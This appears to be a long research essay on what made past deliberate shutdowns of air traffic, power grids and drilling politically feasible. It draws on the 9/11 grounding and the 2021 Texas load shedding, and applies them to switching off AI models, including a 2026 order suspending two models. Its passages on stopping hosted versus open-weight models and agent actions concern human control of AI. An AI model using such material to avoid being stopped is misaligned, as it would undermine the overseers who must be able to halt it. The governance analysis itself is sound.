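# What made past deliberate shutdowns of networks and grids politically feasible, and what they imply for switching off AI

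## What a deliberate shutdown is and how to judge whether it was feasible

A deliberate shutdown is a decision to stop a working system or cut it back sharply. Governments and operators of large networks have stopped or cut back air traffic, electricity supply, nuclear reactors and internet access. In June 2026 a US government order led the American AI developer Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released. A change freeze is a milder measure, in which an organisation keeps its computers running but forbids changes to the software. Many organisations adopted one around the start of 2000.

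The operator is the body that physically carries out a shutdown, such as an air traffic control centre, a grid company, a telecom carrier or an AI company. Sometimes the operator also makes the decision. More often a government or a central control room decides, and the operator has to be willing and able to comply.

### Decisions, failures and automatic trips

The definition excludes failures, and electricity best shows the difference. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When power stations fail and demand stays high, the frequency of the current drops. If it stays low for too long, the remaining generators disconnect automatically, which can bring down the whole grid and cause a blackout. To prevent this, grid operators deliberately cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. NERSA's *NRS 048-9* (2023), a code that South Africa's energy regulator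 approved, describes load shedding as a controlled reduction that interrupts customers in rotation, and adds that the press may call it "rolling blackouts". That term hides a large difference, because restoring power to everyone after a real blackout could take days to weeks.

Some load shedding happens without any decision at the time. Relays in Texas must disconnect at least 5 percent of demand when the frequency falls from its normal 60 hertz to 59.3, and at least 25 percent by 58.5, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body that sets North American grid standards. These relays typically act within half a second. Engineers chose the thresholds long before, and nobody in a control room chooses between districts when the circuit opens. The definition therefore excludes automatic protection but includes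 manual load shedding, in which a control room tells utilities how many megawatts to drop.

An attack can prompt a deliberate shutdown, though the attack itself isn't one. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, other trusts switched off their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Patients whose appointments were cancelled would have noticed no difference between the two.

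Outage figures often mix these categories. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the cold spell of February 2021, but ice and fallen lines cut off some of them, so the figure overstates how many lost power because of the grid operator's orders.

### A test in four parts

Philosophers use a broad idea of feasibility. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith define the feasible as roughly whatever people "could actually bring about". That definition suits plans for the future, where much of the argument is over what "could" means. Past shutdowns allow a narrower test because there is a record of what people did. A deliberate shutdown was politically feasible if somebody ordered it, the operators obeyed, it lasted as long as intended, and the power to order it survived later review by courts or legislatures.

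A shutdown can pass some parts of this test and fail others. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court treated this as contempt, but an appeal court disagreed because the injunction applied only to the measure it named. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, notes that the injunction blocked the moratorium but left the power to impose one intact. On the four-part test, the first order failed on duration, but the underlying power survived.

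When an order has no end date, "as long as intended" in the test has to mean until the stated condition is met. Surviving review means little where no independent court or legislature can object. A government that cuts off a country's internet, gets every carrier to comply and faces no judge has carried out a feasible shutdown by this test, but the shutdown may still have been unlawful or unwise.

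### Why the ability to stop is not enough

Before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a transit station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case because everything engineering and law could supply was in place. The escalator had a stop button, and nobody needed permission to press it.

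In a large network, operators also need the authority to shut down part of the system and the knowledge that they must do so. NERC's *Load Shedding Plans* (2005), an early standard for grid operators, required them to have both "the capability and authority to shed load", and to shed it once other remedies had run out rather than risk an uncontrolled failure. The biggest blackout in North American history had happened less than two years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that official investigators concluded the utility FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, but the company "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system".

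There is some evidence on what tends to be missing when nobody stops a harmful AI system. Perez took about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and had two language models from different laboratories classify them independently under a protocol fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents, and in roughly 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical means to intervene but no clear authority to use it. With vehicles and robots, there was mostly no practical means to intervene. Whether somebody could have stopped a system is a judgement about events that never happened, so I would not rely on the exact shares, but the contrast between the two groups is plausible.

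People may also disobey someone who has formal authority. Chatham House compared the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, and found that decisions came quickly where people recognised an authority as legitimate, and fragmented or stalled where they contested it. The crises sped up the use of existing mandates and procedures but rarely created new ones. Three cases chosen for their differences cannot establish a general rule, but they give a reason to examine the powers and habits in place before each shutdown as well as what happened on the day.

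### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each shutdown: who ordered it, who carried it out, what evidence the order required, whom it harmed, and what ended it.

We can answer most of these questions for the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, ordered it on 13 March 2019, after two crashes abroad. China had grounded the aircraft two days earlier and the European regulator one day earlier. Airlines carried out the order, and aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence within days of the second crash, before anyone had established a cause. Airlines bore much of the immediate cost because they had to park their jets and find others. The order had no end date and stayed in force until November 2020, when the FAA issued a directive listing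 the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez points out that the aircraft could return to service once there was proof of a repair, even if the accident investigations were unfinished.

The person who orders a shutdown and the people who carry it out often know different things. In Texas, the grid operator sets how much demand to cut, and local utilities choose which circuits to turn off. The utilities spare some circuits, such as those serving hospitals and police stations, so other customers bear more of the outages. What the utilities know about their circuits can therefore determine who loses power.

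People can also have evidence of danger and still not order a shutdown. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

### The shutdowns that nobody ordered

Famous shutdowns are a biased sample of shutdown decisions. A shutdown order leaves a document, a recorded time and usually a customer complaint. An official who considers a shutdown and decides against it may leave no record unless a disaster follows and investigators ask why. Few people outside FirstEnergy would have heard of its missed chance in 2003 if the grid had not collapsed.

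Studying only the shutdown orders that were issued makes shutdowns look easier to obtain than they are. Adding only the refusals that ended in disaster makes refusal look more reckless than it was, because the refusals that turned out well are still missing. When a precautionary shutdown succeeds, it is also hard to show that the harm would have happened without it.

Winter emergencies on American grids partly avoid this problem, because official bodies also studied the near-misses. In February 2011, cold weather made 14,702 megawatts of generation unavailable at the worst point, and operators cut about 5,400 megawatts of firm load, meaning customers entitled to uninterrupted power. In January 2018, a cold spell made 15,600 megawatts unavailable, but operators relied on voluntary reductions and cut no firm load. FERC and NERC call the 2018 event a near-miss. One grid operator calculated that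 losing its largest single source of generation would have forced it to cut customers off. The two emergencies struck different grids, so the comparison cannot isolate what made the difference, but it does show that the size of a shortfall alone does not determine whether operators order customers to be cut off.

The AI Incident Database records harms, so it may omit systems that somebody stopped in time. The share of all dangerous situations in which nobody intervened could therefore be lower than the 80 percent found among recorded incidents.

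Refused, reversed and unlawful shutdowns therefore deserve as much attention as successful ones. The table includes two cases in which no order came.

| Case | Date | Scope | Duration | Who gave the order | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace | 11 September 2001 | About 4,500 aircraft in flight | About two days | FAA national operations manager | FAA authority over air traffic |
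| Cleveland-area grid | 14 August 2003 | Part of FirstEnergy's system | None | Nobody | Voluntary reliability guidelines |
| US deepwater drilling | 2010 | Deepwater wells | Six months ordered; court blocked the first order | Department of the Interior | Federal offshore drilling law |
| South Central US grids | January 2018 | No firm load cut | None | Nobody | Grid reliability standards |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 13 March 2019 | US operators and US airspace | About 20 months | FAA | Federal aviation statute |
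| Texas grid | From 15 February 2021 | Up to 20,000 megawatts | Over 70 hours | ERCOT, the Texas grid operator | Standard EOP-011-1 and ERCOT rules |
| Two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | All customers | Until 1 July, with access returning in stages | Commerce Department | Export-control directive; statute unstated |

### How an AI model runs, and what stopping one involves

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers using large amounts of data. Further adjustment, known as post-training, shapes how the model behaves. To answer a question, computers load the weights and calculate a reply, a step called inference. The largest models usually run on specialised chips in data centres, and people use them through an account or by connecting their own software.

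A provider can cut access to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems in use, lists several degrees of restriction: limiting how often users can send requests, suspending a customer, retiring one version of a model, and closing the whole platform. None of these requires destroying the weights, so the provider can later restore the service.

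A provider can cut off one group of users only if it can identify them. The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained.

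An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer can take down the official copy but cannot recall the others. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, judge that shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward. They consider it much harder, and perhaps impossible, once copies have spread across personal computers.

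Stopping the use of AI models and stopping their training are separate measures, because a developer can still train a successor after its users are cut off, and existing models can keep running after training halts. Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training, post-training and inference, and note that if a dangerous model already exists, governments would need to focus on restricting its use.

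AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, add another place to intervene. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and ordinary software with access to the email account sends the message. Perez observes that revoking the software's password or cutting its connection will stop the action whatever the model produces. But an agent may use many such accounts and services, and closing one can leave the rest of its activity running.

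## Grounding every aircraft on 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, outside Washington. A fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Less than 45 minutes after the second impact in New York, the FAA had stopped every take-off in the country and told every aircraft in the air to land.

The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, so it was the operator in this case. In 2001 it tracked long-distance flights from 22 regional centres. A national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, managed traffic across the whole system, and headquarters in Washington had final responsibility. The regional centres often made decisions without consulting one another.

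### From New York to the whole country

Regional air traffic control centers began the shutdown. At 9:04, a minute after the second impact, Boston Center stopped departures from every airport in its area. New York Center then declared "ATC zero", which barred aircraft from taking off, landing or passing through its airspace. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a reconstruction by the 9/11 Commission's staff, puts this at 9:05. According to the FAA's chronology, an order at 9:06 stopped flights bound for New York airspace from taking off in the New York, Boston, Cleveland and Washington regions. At 9:08 the FAA extended that ban to New York-bound flights from anywhere in the country.

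By 9:25 managers knew that two aircraft had crashed, that a third had vanished from radar, and that a hijacker had said over the radio "we have some planes". A manager at the Command Center asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, an order that holds aircraft on the ground but lets those in the air continue. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, executives were still discussing the request when the Command Center ordered the stop.

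The third airliner struck the Pentagon just before 9:38, and the Command Center learned of it from television at 9:42. Ben Sliney, the center's national operations manager, on his first day in the job, then ordered all FAA facilities to tell every airborne aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The FAA puts the order at 9:45, when more than 4,500 aircraft were in the air.

Controllers passed the order on by radio, and airlines sent it to their crews through ACARS, a text-message link to the cockpit. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), a trade-press report, described how differently the airlines carried it out. Continental ordered 100 diversions, whereas only three Southwest aircraft diverted. For most flights, the first suitable airport was their planned destination. Gates at the large airports filled within minutes, and later arrivals queued on the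 taxiways. About 120 flights from overseas landed in Canada, which closed its own airspace within the hour.

The formal notices came about an hour after the landings began. At 10:39 the FAA published a notice halting take-offs and landings at all airports, and at 11:06 the Command Center issued an advisory suspending operations across the system.

The shutdown came too late to keep the hijacked aircraft on the ground. The last of the four took off at 8:42 and was hijacked at about 9:28, before the order to land. The shutdown could only guard against further attackers, and nobody knew whether there were any. Several reports of other hijackings that morning turned out to be false. The FAA acted on suspicion, and it stopped every aircraft because it had no quick way to tell which were safe.

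### Who decided, and when the sky was clear

Officials gave at least three accounts of who issued the orders. In the first days, the Department of Transportation credited its secretary, Norman Mineta, with grounding all airborne traffic at 9:25. AIN (2007), a follow-up written in autumn 2001 despite its online date, traced the process to New York Center instead. In that account, Mineta gave a verbal order, and the FAA administrator, Jane Garvey, issued the national ground stop at 9:26 and signed a written version at 9:29. The FAA had still not named who gave the first orders.

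Sliney testified under oath at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004). Commissioner Slade Gorton suggested that the two decisions "at one level at least weren't yours to make". Sliney agreed, but said he had believed he had the authority because his job was to keep the national airspace safe and efficient. He called the national ground stop a natural extension of the regional ones. He credited the order to land to the supervisors and specialists around him, who "were searching for something more to do" when the Pentagon was hit.

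The Commission's version has the best support, since its staff worked from recordings, logs and interviews. The department's first version is the weakest. It puts the order to land all traffic at 9:25, some twenty minutes before the time in the FAA's record, and so seems to have merged two orders. Garvey's signature at 9:29 is compatible with Sliney's account. Most likely, the Command Center gave the order, the administrator made it official within minutes, and the secretary took public responsibility for it.

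Accounts also differ on when the sky was clear. The FAA gives 12:15 p.m. for the 48 contiguous states, while its acting deputy administrator, Monte Belger, told the Commission 12:16. *Shutting Down the Sky*, Dwyre's National Archives account drawn from FAA records, also gives 12:16. AIN's field reports put the last landing in the continental United States at 2:07 p.m., and nobody has reconciled that with the earlier times. The number of aircraft is uncertain too. Officials gave figures of 4,300, 4,546 and 4,873. The highest, Garvey's, left out private pilots flying by sight without an instrument flight plan. On any of these figures, controllers guided several thousand aircraft to the ground in a few hours without an accident.

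### The wartime plan on the shelf

The United States already had a plan for clearing its airspace. SCATANA (Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids) dated from 1971 and replaced earlier Cold War versions. Under the plan, once the authorities had confirmed a defence emergency, all non-military aircraft would go to diversion airports. A priority list then determined who could fly, starting with the president, the Canadian prime minister and aircraft defending the continent.

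Officials had come close to grounding all civil aircraft once before, on 9 November 1979. Somebody at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, mistook a simulation on a computer tape for a real attack, and controllers in one region prepared to ground the aircraft. Staff found the error within six minutes and withdrew the order.

Nobody formally invoked SCATANA in 2001. AIN first reported that the authorities had launched the plan's key procedures without using its name, which implies that they had the plan in mind. After the FAA retrieved the document from its archives, AIN later judged that the officials in charge had probably not known it existed. The Command Center's staff had worked from common sense and the best information they had, and their actions happened to resemble the plan. AIN named no official who admitted not knowing about SCATANA, so this is a journalist's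 inference, though it fits Belger's testimony that decision-makers were reacting "in an untested environment".

### Sky Shield, the groundings of 1960 to 1962

Garvey told Congress ten days after the attacks that all civil aircraft had been grounded for the first time in American history. The FAA later narrowed the claim to the first unplanned grounding, because the government had carried out three scheduled groundings before.

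Sky Shield was a series of exercises in which bombers simulated a Soviet attack so that NORAD could test its radars and fighters. The exercises required clearing civil aircraft from the skies over Canada and the United States, except Hawaii. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* gives the hours, the number of flights and some of the costs.

| Exercise | Eastern time | Airline flights cancelled or delayed | Reported cost |
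|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Shield I | 10 September 1960, 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. | About 1,000 in the US and 310 in Canada (forecast) | About $500,000 at nine airlines |
| Sky Shield II | 14 October 1961, 1 p.m. to 1 a.m. | 2,900 | No figure given |
| Sky Shield III | 2 September 1962, from 3 p.m. for five and a half hours | 1,800 in the US and 130 in Canada | $1 million |

The government gave about eight weeks' notice of the first exercise and more than two months' of the second. Airlines used the time to move passengers and crews to other flights. About fifty airports held open days during Sky Shield II, and 40,000 people came to look at the parked airliners in Los Angeles. San Diego's airport switched off the power in its terminal and carried out twelve hours of repairs.

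The airlines cooperated with the first exercise. Afterwards, their trade association told the FAA that they would support another if the military needed it, but asked for at least 90 days' notice and a Saturday night in a three-day holiday weekend, when few people would be flying. *This Is Only a Test* attributes the easy acceptance to this advance notice and to strong public support for the military.

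Smithsonian magazine's *The Day Nobody Flew* describes the groundings as voluntary. The airlines were willing, but an order in the Code of Federal Regulations legally required civilian pilots to be on the ground or outside the exercise area. It exempted flights needed for health or safety, such as those fighting fires or carrying patients.

Sky Shield III, in 1962, included the closest thing to a rehearsal for 2001. The Air Force sent up 319 training jets from unannounced places, and controllers had to land them at civil airports away from the likely targets. All had landed within 49 minutes in Canada and 72 minutes in the United States. NORAD planned a fourth exercise for 1963, but the bomber command objected that regional exercises were cheaper and gave better training. The rehearsal proved that controllers could clear the sky quickly, but they stopped practising the procedure and it had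 been forgotten by 2001, so the rehearsal cannot explain why they managed it that day.

### Reopening in stages

Stopping had taken less than an hour to order. Restarting took weeks, and it caused more argument.

On 12 September Mineta extended the ground stop but let diverted flights finish their journeys, with only their original passengers on board. Before an airport could reopen, it had to search every aircraft and terminal, end kerbside check-in, and let only people with tickets past the security screeners. Each airport reported to the local FAA manager that it had complied, and the Command Center kept the national list.

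Commercial flights could resume from 11 a.m. on 13 September, about two days after the shutdown, at any airport that met an 11-point security certification. A day-by-day log by AIN (2007), also written in September 2001, shows the number of certified airports growing from 52 to at least 200 within three hours. By 4:30 that afternoon, 250 commercial aircraft were in the air. But Northwest Airlines halted its flights again that evening after security scares, and a week after the attacks only 60 percent of commercial flights had returned.

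The restrictions on private flying caused the most resentment. On the morning of the 13th Mineta announced that private aircraft could fly again, then withdrew permission at about 11 a.m. because the FBI and the CIA objected. The National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that fly their own aircraft, urged its members to write and telephone in protest. On the 14th the FAA allowed private pilots to fly on instruments under a controller's supervision, except near New York and Washington. Most pilots who fly by sight had to wait until the 19th. Crop dusters had permission to fly on the 14th but lost it two days later, after the FAA received what it called credible threats of a chemical attack. They regained it on the 18th and lost it again on the 23rd. Reagan National, the airport closest to central Washington, stayed shut until 4 October, when it reopened with flights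 to only eight airports.

Airline flights could resume at an airport once it met a list of conditions, so for airliners there is little basis for the complaint, reported by AIN, that the stages of reopening "to some appeared arbitrary". Among foreign airlines, officials let Aeroflot and Turkish Airlines return early because they thought carriers with a history of security threats had better passenger screening.

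The complaint has more force for private flying. Private pilots had no comparable list of conditions for ending the restrictions. The rules changed within hours, apparently in response to intelligence that the public could not see, and AIN credited the business association's lobbying with winning some of the releases. Poor communication made this worse. When the FAA's overloaded website came back on 13 September, it still listed delays of 15 minutes or less at all 30 major airports, although one official said nothing was flying.

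### Flight cuts in 2025 and a network fault in 2026

In two later cases, the FAA restricted traffic without an attack to justify it. By November 2025, a lapse in federal funding had left controllers working without pay for more than a month. The FAA issued an emergency order requiring airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 airports by 4 percent on 7 November, rising in steps to 10 percent on 14 November. It cited pilots' reports of tired controllers, as well as a couple of near misses on the ground.

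The cuts never reached 10 percent, because a new order on 12 November held them at 6 percent as staffing improved. Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, told the Senate in *Flying on Empty* that a 6 percent cut at the 40 airports meant about 875 cancellations a day and disruption for 60,000 passengers. His group estimated that a 10 percent cut would cost the whole economy up to $580 million a day. The group was lobbying Congress for money and legislation, and its estimate includes indirect effects such as lost visitor spending. Sununu blamed Congress for letting the funding lapse and did not dispute the FAA's power to order the cuts.

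On 13 November 2026, the FAA ordered another nationwide ground stop after a communications fault affected all the regional control centres. It cited "extraordinary circumstances and reasons for safety".

The wording comes from ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). The stop lasted about five hours, the longest in 25 years, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop* (2026). More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. At least 827 flights diverted, most back to the airport they had left. Airlines had scheduled about 11,000 departures, with more than 1.5 million passengers, for the rest of the day.

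The ground stop was a deliberate response to an accidental fault. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, testified that a contractor trying to solve a network problem had set off the failure (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). NPR reported from the same hearing that the trouble went back to at least 21 October, when a technician tried to install new communications equipment in Arkansas. Several other large organisations had outages that week, but the government saw "zero" indication of a link or an attack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

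The order of events resembled that of 2001. The FAA imposed the stop, and officials informed President Trump within 30 minutes, according to CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026). That evening the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed old equipment and asked Congress for more money to replace it. He also warned that more such outages would follow.

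### Why the order held

Five things, some more important than others, could explain why the 2001 order worked: a single operator, trained controllers, an attack everyone could see, a safe way to stop, and ministers who adopted the decision.

Pilots obeyed largely because a single operator, the FAA, ran air traffic control. Airline pilots were already talking to its controllers and following their instructions. Compliance was weakest where that contact was missing. The country had more than 15,000 airports without a control tower, and officials admitted that they would struggle to stop private pilots taking off from them. On 12 September two fighters escorted a small Cessna to the ground for breaking the order. Once limited flights resumed, some private operators gave false call signs to get into the air.

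Controllers could draw on their training even though the scale was new, because they landed aircraft every day and had used regional ground stops before. Sliney told the 9/11 Commission that the national stop was "a matter of scope, not of unfamiliarity with the remedy".

A failure on the same morning supports this. At about 9:36 Cleveland Center asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93, the fourth hijacked airliner. The Command Center replied that people well above it had to decide. Thirteen minutes later it raised the matter with headquarters, where an official answered that "everybody just left the room". Nobody at headquarters made the request. With much the same information, the FAA grounded the whole country in minutes but could not settle a question that its procedures reserved for senior officials. The comparison is imperfect, because sending fighters after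 an airliner is a more serious step than telling it to land, but it suggests that the Command Center's freedom to act without approval mattered at least as much as the evidence it had.

The visible attack probably explains why airlines and passengers put up with a two-day shutdown without warning, when in 1961 the same industry had wanted 90 days' notice of a single night. An attack is not necessary for a stop of a few hours, since Sky Shield and the 2026 ground stop both halted flights without one.

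The effect of having a safe end state is harder to measure, because every aviation case has one. All flights end in a landing, so the order changed only when and where the planes landed. Sliney's staff did not have to work out what else might break if they stopped the system. The problems came later, when passengers were stranded, crews were in the wrong places and airlines lost revenue. Congress soon took up a rescue package for the airlines.

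The Command Center did not wait for ministers, so they do not explain the speed of the first hour. They mattered more over the next two days, when somebody had to set conditions for reopening and resist pressure to drop them. Their support may also have protected the people who acted first. Sliney testified that his decisions had neither helped nor hurt his career, and the Commission's staff praised how controllers carried out an "unprecedented order".

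Belger was less confident about the next emergency. He told the Commission in 2004 that the new Transportation Security Administration had taken over some decisions from the FAA administrator, and that the military had gained a larger role. He urged the agencies to test their procedures together so that nobody would hesitate over who was in charge.

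## Load shedding: cutting some customers to save the grid

The FAA could clear the whole sky because every flight has to land eventually, but grid operators can't switch everyone off without causing the blackout they are trying to prevent. Instead, they disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied, so somebody has to choose who loses power. Engineers and regulators make most of those choices in advance, through standards, alert levels and lists of protected circuits. Texas relied on such rules for three days in February 2021, and South Africa relied on a different set, on and off, from 2007 to 2025.

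### How frequency shows a shortfall

Supply and demand have to match from second to second because a grid stores very little electricity. Most large power stations generate electricity with heavy spinning machines. On an American grid these turn in step, often at 3,600 revolutions a minute, which produces a current that alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz. When customers draw more power than the stations are producing, the extra energy comes from the machines' motion, so they slow down. The frequency, which FERC and NERC compare to a patient's pulse, then falls across the whole grid, so a control room can detect a shortage anywhere by watching it.

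The speed of the initial fall depends on how large the shortfall is and how much energy the spinning machines hold:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

Here df/dt is the rate at which the frequency starts to fall, f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall in megawatts, and E is the stored rotational energy in megawatt-seconds. The 2 appears because a spinning object's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a machine that loses 2 percent of its energy slows by about 1 percent.

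Suppose a 60-hertz grid holds 200,000 megawatt-seconds of rotational energy and suddenly falls 1,000 megawatts short. The frequency starts to drop at 60 × 1,000 / 400,000, or 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing else responded, it would take less than five seconds to reach 59.3 hertz, where Texas relays start disconnecting customers.

Other controls normally respond first. Within seconds, turbine governors raise output at any station with spare capacity. In Texas, some large electricity users have agreed to act as a reserve, and their equipment disconnects automatically when the grid's frequency falls to 59.7 hertz. Operators can then start more power stations or ask for further reductions.

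Two Texas failures from 2009 and 2010 show how much the stored energy matters. In one, the grid lost 890 megawatts of generation while demand was about 49,000 megawatts. In the other, it lost 837 megawatts, but demand was only about 24,000 megawatts and fewer machines were spinning, so the frequency fell more than twice as fast.

### From a national standard to a local switch

In 2005 Congress replaced the voluntary guidelines that applied in the Cleveland case with mandatory reliability standards, which NERC writes and FERC approves. The standard in force in 2021 required companies that run transmission lines to have a plan for manually cutting off customers and to be able to carry it out quickly enough to deal with an emergency.

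ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, applied this through three alert levels, each tied mainly to the reserve power available within seconds. Level 1 applied when reserves fell below 2,300 megawatts and operators did not expect them to recover within half an hour. ERCOT could then call on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand. Level 2 applied when reserves fell below 1,750 megawatts or operators could not hold the frequency above 59.91 hertz. Level 3 applied below 1,430 megawatts and allowed ERCOT to order cuts to firm load.

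An order to cut 1,000 megawatts went to all the transmission companies at once, divided among them in fixed shares. Oncor had to cut 36 percent and CenterPoint 25 percent. The shares did not reflect the value of lost load, which is the estimated economic cost of each unit of electricity not delivered. The local utilities then decided which circuits to open. Control rooms could disconnect most circuits remotely, but some companies had to send a crew.

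On the morning of 14 February, ERCOT warned the state's utility commission that it might have to declare an emergency that day. Its control room could order the cuts without waiting for the commission or the governor to approve them, just as the FAA's Command Center could act in 2001 before informing its superiors.

Operators have time to order manual cuts only when the grid's frequency falls slowly. In a faster fall, automatic relays disconnect customers. Texas utilities reserve circuits carrying at least a quarter of demand for these relays and try not to cut them manually, because a relay can't relieve the grid by disconnecting a circuit that is already off. This precaution later made it harder to share the outages among customers.

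### Forty minutes in Texas

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January of temperatures like those of February 2011, when Texas had last cut off customers in a freeze. But ERCOT's published winter outlook had forecast peak demand of 57,699 megawatts, or 67,200 in an extreme case. Demand reached 69,871 megawatts at 8 p.m. on 14 February.

Power stations then began to fail in large numbers as instruments and wind turbine blades froze and gas-fired stations ran short of fuel. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, a summary of the inquiry's preliminary findings, reports that ERCOT lost 15,000 megawatts of generation between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 megawatts from neighbouring grids.

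ERCOT declared level 1 at 12:15 a.m. on 15 February and level 2 at 1:07. By 1:18 it had so little spare capacity that the loss of a single 133-megawatt unit, tiny for a grid of that size, lowered the frequency by about 0.03 hertz. At 1:20 ERCOT declared level 3 and ordered the first cuts.

| Time on 15 February | Frequency in hertz | New cuts ordered, in megawatts | Total ordered, in megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
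| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 a.m. | Recovering | 2,000 | 10,500 |

The first cut seemed to work, because the frequency was back at 60 hertz by 1:26. Then more power stations failed, and at 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. Generators can run below that level for nine minutes before protective relays disconnect them to prevent damage. If the frequency had stayed that low, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected at once, and the rest of the Texas grid would probably have failed too.

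The frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54, so close to the threshold for automatic cuts that some relays operated anyway and disconnected about 276 megawatts of demand. The larger manual cuts then took effect. The frequency climbed back above 59.4 hertz after four minutes and 23 seconds, with just over four and a half minutes left on the countdown.

FERC judged that the operators made the correct decision. With hindsight, their first two orders were too small. The low and rapidly changing frequency knocked out nearly 4,000 megawatts of coal and gas generation that night, so each minute of delay added to the shortage. But a much larger order at 1:20 would have been hard to defend, because six minutes later the problem appeared to be over. The operators had rules for when to cut, but they had to decide how much to cut by judging which power stations would fail next.

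### Three days and 246 deaths

The night's orders saved the grid, but the shortage continued. ERCOT kept adding to the cuts as more stations failed, and by 7 p.m. on 15 February it had ordered 20,000 megawatts off, the largest manual load shedding in American history. Shortly before midnight on the 17th, it ordered the last customers reconnected. Coleman's NERC presentation, *2021 Cold Weather*, puts the duration of the cuts at 70.5 hours.

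The two neighbouring grids were also short of power that week, but together they imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east, where the weather was milder. One cut up to 2,718 megawatts of firm load to cover its power shortage, for a little over four hours in total, and the other cut 700 megawatts for less than three hours. ERCOT's isolation from other grids largely explains why its cuts lasted days.

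The outages reached over 4.5 million Texans and lasted up to four days in some homes, though ERCOT's orders did not cause all of them. Coleman reports 3.7 million customers without power. A customer is usually a whole household or business, so the number of people affected may well have been higher than 4.5 million.

The state's final count was 246 deaths, up from 210, and some experts thought the true number was higher (Svitek, *Texas puts final estimate of winter storm death toll at 246*, 2022). According to Insurance Journal (2022), exposure to extreme cold killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or over. Another 25 died when an existing illness worsened, for example because they could not get dialysis or oxygen. Carbon monoxide killed 19, fires ten, and falls or other injuries nine.

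Load shedding did not cause all of these storm deaths. Dangerous roads caused 22, and others might have happened in houses that lost power because a line came down. The alternative to load shedding was a collapse of the whole grid, which would have left everyone in the same cold, probably for longer. Still, most of the dead were people for whom a long outage was especially dangerous, and the plan was to keep outages short.

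### Why the outages did not rotate

Rotation is meant to give each group of customers a short turn without power. In Texas, many people instead lost power for days while others never lost it.

The utilities ran out of circuits they could switch off in order to restore others. Between 15 and 16 February, the manual cuts amounted to 14 to 28 percent of ERCOT's peak demand. The utilities had to reserve at least another 25 percent for the automatic relays to cut. They also kept on a further share that supplied hospitals and other protected users, along with every home on the same circuits. The head of Austin's city utility said it had nothing left to switch off so that other customers could come back on.

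Each new cut also made the next one harder, because the circuits reserved for the relays made up a growing share of the remaining load. One transmission company found that these circuits carried more than 60 percent of its load at times, far above the required 25 percent. On ERCOT's advice, some companies eventually used relay circuits for manual cuts, which reduced the protection against another sudden fall in frequency.

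Restoring a circuit after a long outage is difficult too. Heaters that normally switch on and off at different times all start at once when the power returns, so the circuit can draw much more than its usual peak.

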